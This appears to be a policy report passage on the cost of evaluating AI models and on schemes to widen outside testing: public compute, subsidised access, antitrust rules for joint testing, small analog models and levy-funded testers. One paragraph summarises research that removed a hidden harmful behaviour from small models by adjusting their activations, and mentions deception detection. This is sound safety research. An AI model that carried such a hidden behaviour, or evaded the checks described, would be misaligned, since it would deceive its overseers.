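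A trusted organisation could keep test questions private, run them on everyone's models and publish only the scores. Abbas and colleagues propose something like this, because in 2025 there was no standard way for outsiders to use private test sets. But readers couldn't check the questions or the grading, so they would have to trust the scores.

Groups that reuse public results still need to check them. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official record for a Pythia model contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score. On another, the same instructions selected different examples in the rerun than in the official run.

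An independent second run would raise the four organisations' bill from $40,000 to $80,000, which is still half what they would pay separately. The second group should set up the test itself, because rerunning the same faulty software would probably reproduce the fault.

### Public computing

Public computing schemes reduce the advantage of wealth. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers computing power, data and models. The US National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, says it has supported more than 800 research projects. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put the scheme into law, Roll Call reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

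In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the scheme, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for coordination, training and a website. Government, universities and private partners, which have included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, provide the computing (GovExec, 2026), so the scheme relies partly on companies whose lead it might narrow.

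The donations have been modest. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reports that OpenAI gave the pilot $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. That would pay for about 31 tests at $40,000 each. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits. Anthropic also gave credits, but researchers couldn't use them for work on model safety.

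The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) depends more on public money. It is free to researchers, small firms and start-ups, according to DSIT (2026), and the government has promised more than £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030. *AI Research Resource*, the government's page on the scheme, identifies AIRR's two machines as Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The companies the page lists as partners make chips and computers, not frontier models.

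A user's share is large enough for serious testing. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guide for applicants, first-time users can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, and benchmarking is a permitted use. That would be enough to evaluate ten new designs on The Well, the collection of physics and biology datasets. A route for larger projects, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 chip-hours. On H100-class chips at 25% utilisation, that would allow about 1.3 × 10²³ training operations, roughly one seventy-fifth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

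Researchers can run real development experiments on public machines, but not at the scale of the leading developers. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips provide about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025, so twenty such machines would provide about 6%.

A university can test open-weight models on Isambard-AI, but for closed models such as Claude or GPT it still needs access from the developer.

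### Cheaper access to closed models

If developers sold access at cost, outsiders wouldn't pay the profit margin, and the price of the $250,000 test in the earlier example would fall to $100,000. The developer would lose little if the tester couldn't have paid the full price. If access were free, the developer would bear the $100,000 cost. A regulator that required access at cost would need to inspect the developer's accounts, since outsiders don't know what serving a model costs.

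Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection all offered researchers subsidised access in 2024. OpenAI took four to six weeks to review an application. The developers chose who got access, so they could favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less.

Discounts are of little use to testers who lose their accounts partway through a test. Developers sometimes suspend researchers' accounts because checking whether a model will help a criminal looks much like criminal use. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, closed several accounts belonging to researchers who were studying whether it copied protected works, and didn't refund them.

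Developers can relax their usage rules for outside testers. For a public red-teaming event in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models with high usage limits, and testers didn't risk a ban for their prompts. Harrington and Vermeulen want developers to promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. They also want policymakers to create an independent body to run access schemes, which would stop developers from choosing who tests their models.

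### Joint testing and antitrust law

Developers can also test one another's models, which gives each a view of systems it doesn't own and lets them split the cost of writing tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would draw regulators' attention. The companies may also have wanted to keep their plans secret from a competitor.

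Agreements between competitors can break US antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. An agreement to write a shared test for biological risks would probably be legal under this rule. Felstead thinks the uncertainty still deters companies, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

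The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some antitrust protection. For qualifying research ventures, it requires courts to apply the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-designed safety collaborations could qualify.

Two developers could test their models together under the act's protection. But the act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so agreeing to pause development if both models failed would be much riskier legally. Felstead wants Congress to allow narrow, temporary pauses tied to specific dangers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue new guidance on collaboration to replace the guidelines they withdrew in December 2024.

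There are good reasons to keep the exemption narrow. If customers came to expect a shared test written by the largest developers, those developers could design it to suit their own models or to be expensive for smaller rivals to run. They might also learn one another's release plans. An exemption that required them to publish the results and admit any developer on equal terms would reduce the risk of an unfair test, but it wouldn't remove the risk of their learning one another's plans.

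### Small models that resemble large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring anyone who releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" of it. The developer would train the analog on the same data, then distil the large model into it. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, and anyone could download it within three months of the large model's release. Outsiders could then examine the internals of a model similar to the frontier one, which would reduce the advantage developers get from privileged access.

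The developer would pay. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, of which $70,053 is for training it. This is probably too low if the developer really uses the same data. By a common rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With 15 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure for a large model's training data, the total is

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

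At the rate used earlier for the EU's threshold, that would cost about $1.6 million. A developer that spent $225 million on a final training run could easily afford this, but the cost is 17 times the estimate.

The more serious doubt is whether findings from the small model apply to the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed a hidden harmful behaviour from a model with 0.5 billion parameters by adjusting its internal activity. When they transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the behaviour fell from nearly 100% of trials to less than 5%. In another study, adjustments from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion. The larger models in these experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, but under the proposal they would be 20 to 200 times the size.

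An evaluator can't use the small analog to test for abilities that only the large model has, which might include breaking into a computer network. The analog looks more useful for developing methods, such as ways to detect deception, that the developer could then try on the large model.

Upadhyay and colleagues all work at Martian, an AI company, and one of them led the first experiment. They acknowledge that analogs might reveal trade secrets, help people misuse the larger model or take some of its customers. They argue that releasing Meta's Llama models didn't cost Meta measurable revenue. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a company that depends on selling access to its models has more to lose.

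### A specialist tester paid by levy

A levy could pay for tests that no single organisation would buy. For example, a levy on ten developers that each release four models a year could fund the hypothetical suite that costs $5 million to build and $50,000 to run.

| Who tests | Test suites built | Runs | Total cost | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer tests its own models | 10 | 40 | $52 million | $1.3 million |
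| One specialist tests all the models | 1 | 40 | $7 million | $175,000 |
| Two specialists each test all the models | 2 | 80 | $14 million | $350,000 |

Using one specialist would save $45 million. A levy on every developer, in proportion to its revenue, would prevent any of them from waiting for the others to pay. The $7 million would be less than 0.01% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone, which is about $85 billion a year on the estimates given earlier. At 0.01%, a developer with $20 million in revenue would pay $2,000. A levy would also make the tester less dependent on pleasing developers, because they couldn't take their business elsewhere after a bad result.

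But a single specialist would be hard to replace, for the same reason that it saves money. A new tester would have to spend $5 million on a suite before it could compete, while the first would already have one and a guaranteed income. The first could become slow or expensive, and developers might tune their models to its tests. If it overlooked a danger, there might be nobody else with the means to notice. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that no single organisation should be responsible for all external research, partly because it would become a bottleneck.

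Paying for a second specialist would reduce these risks. In the example, two testers that each built a suite and tested every model would cost $14 million, which is $38 million less than separate testing by the developers. Each could find the other's mistakes, and if either did poor work, the government could give its contract to a newcomer. They should also publish any methods that don't need to be secret, so that universities and customers can check them without joining the scheme.

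To test unreleased models, the specialists would still need either a legal right or the kind of permission METR now has.

### Knowledge, ability and market share

These measures would spread knowledge of models more than the ability to build them, and would have little direct effect on market share.

| Measure | Knowledge of models | Ability to build models | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared results | Yes, mainly of released models | Slightly | Little effect |
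| Open testing software | Yes | Slightly | Little effect |
| Public computing | Yes, mainly of open-weight models | Yes, on a small scale | Could help some start-ups |
| Cheaper access for testers | Yes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Joint testing | Yes, for those taking part | Slightly, for those taking part | Could favour those taking part |
| Small analog models | Yes, if findings carry over | Yes, for small models | Could help sellers of cheap models |
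| Levy-funded specialists | Yes, if they publish | Little effect | Could help little-known developers |

Public computing and analog models do the most to help people build models. Public computing lets a researcher train a small model and find out which ideas work. An analog model gives a start-up some of what the developer learned from its experiments, already built into the model. Neither would cover the billions of dollars that the largest developers spend on research compute.

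Levy-funded testing could help lesser-known developers gain market share by giving buyers more reason to trust them. A bank may hesitate to buy from an unfamiliar start-up, but a good report from a respected tester would make it more likely to consider the company. The start-up would still need a competitive product and a way to reach customers.
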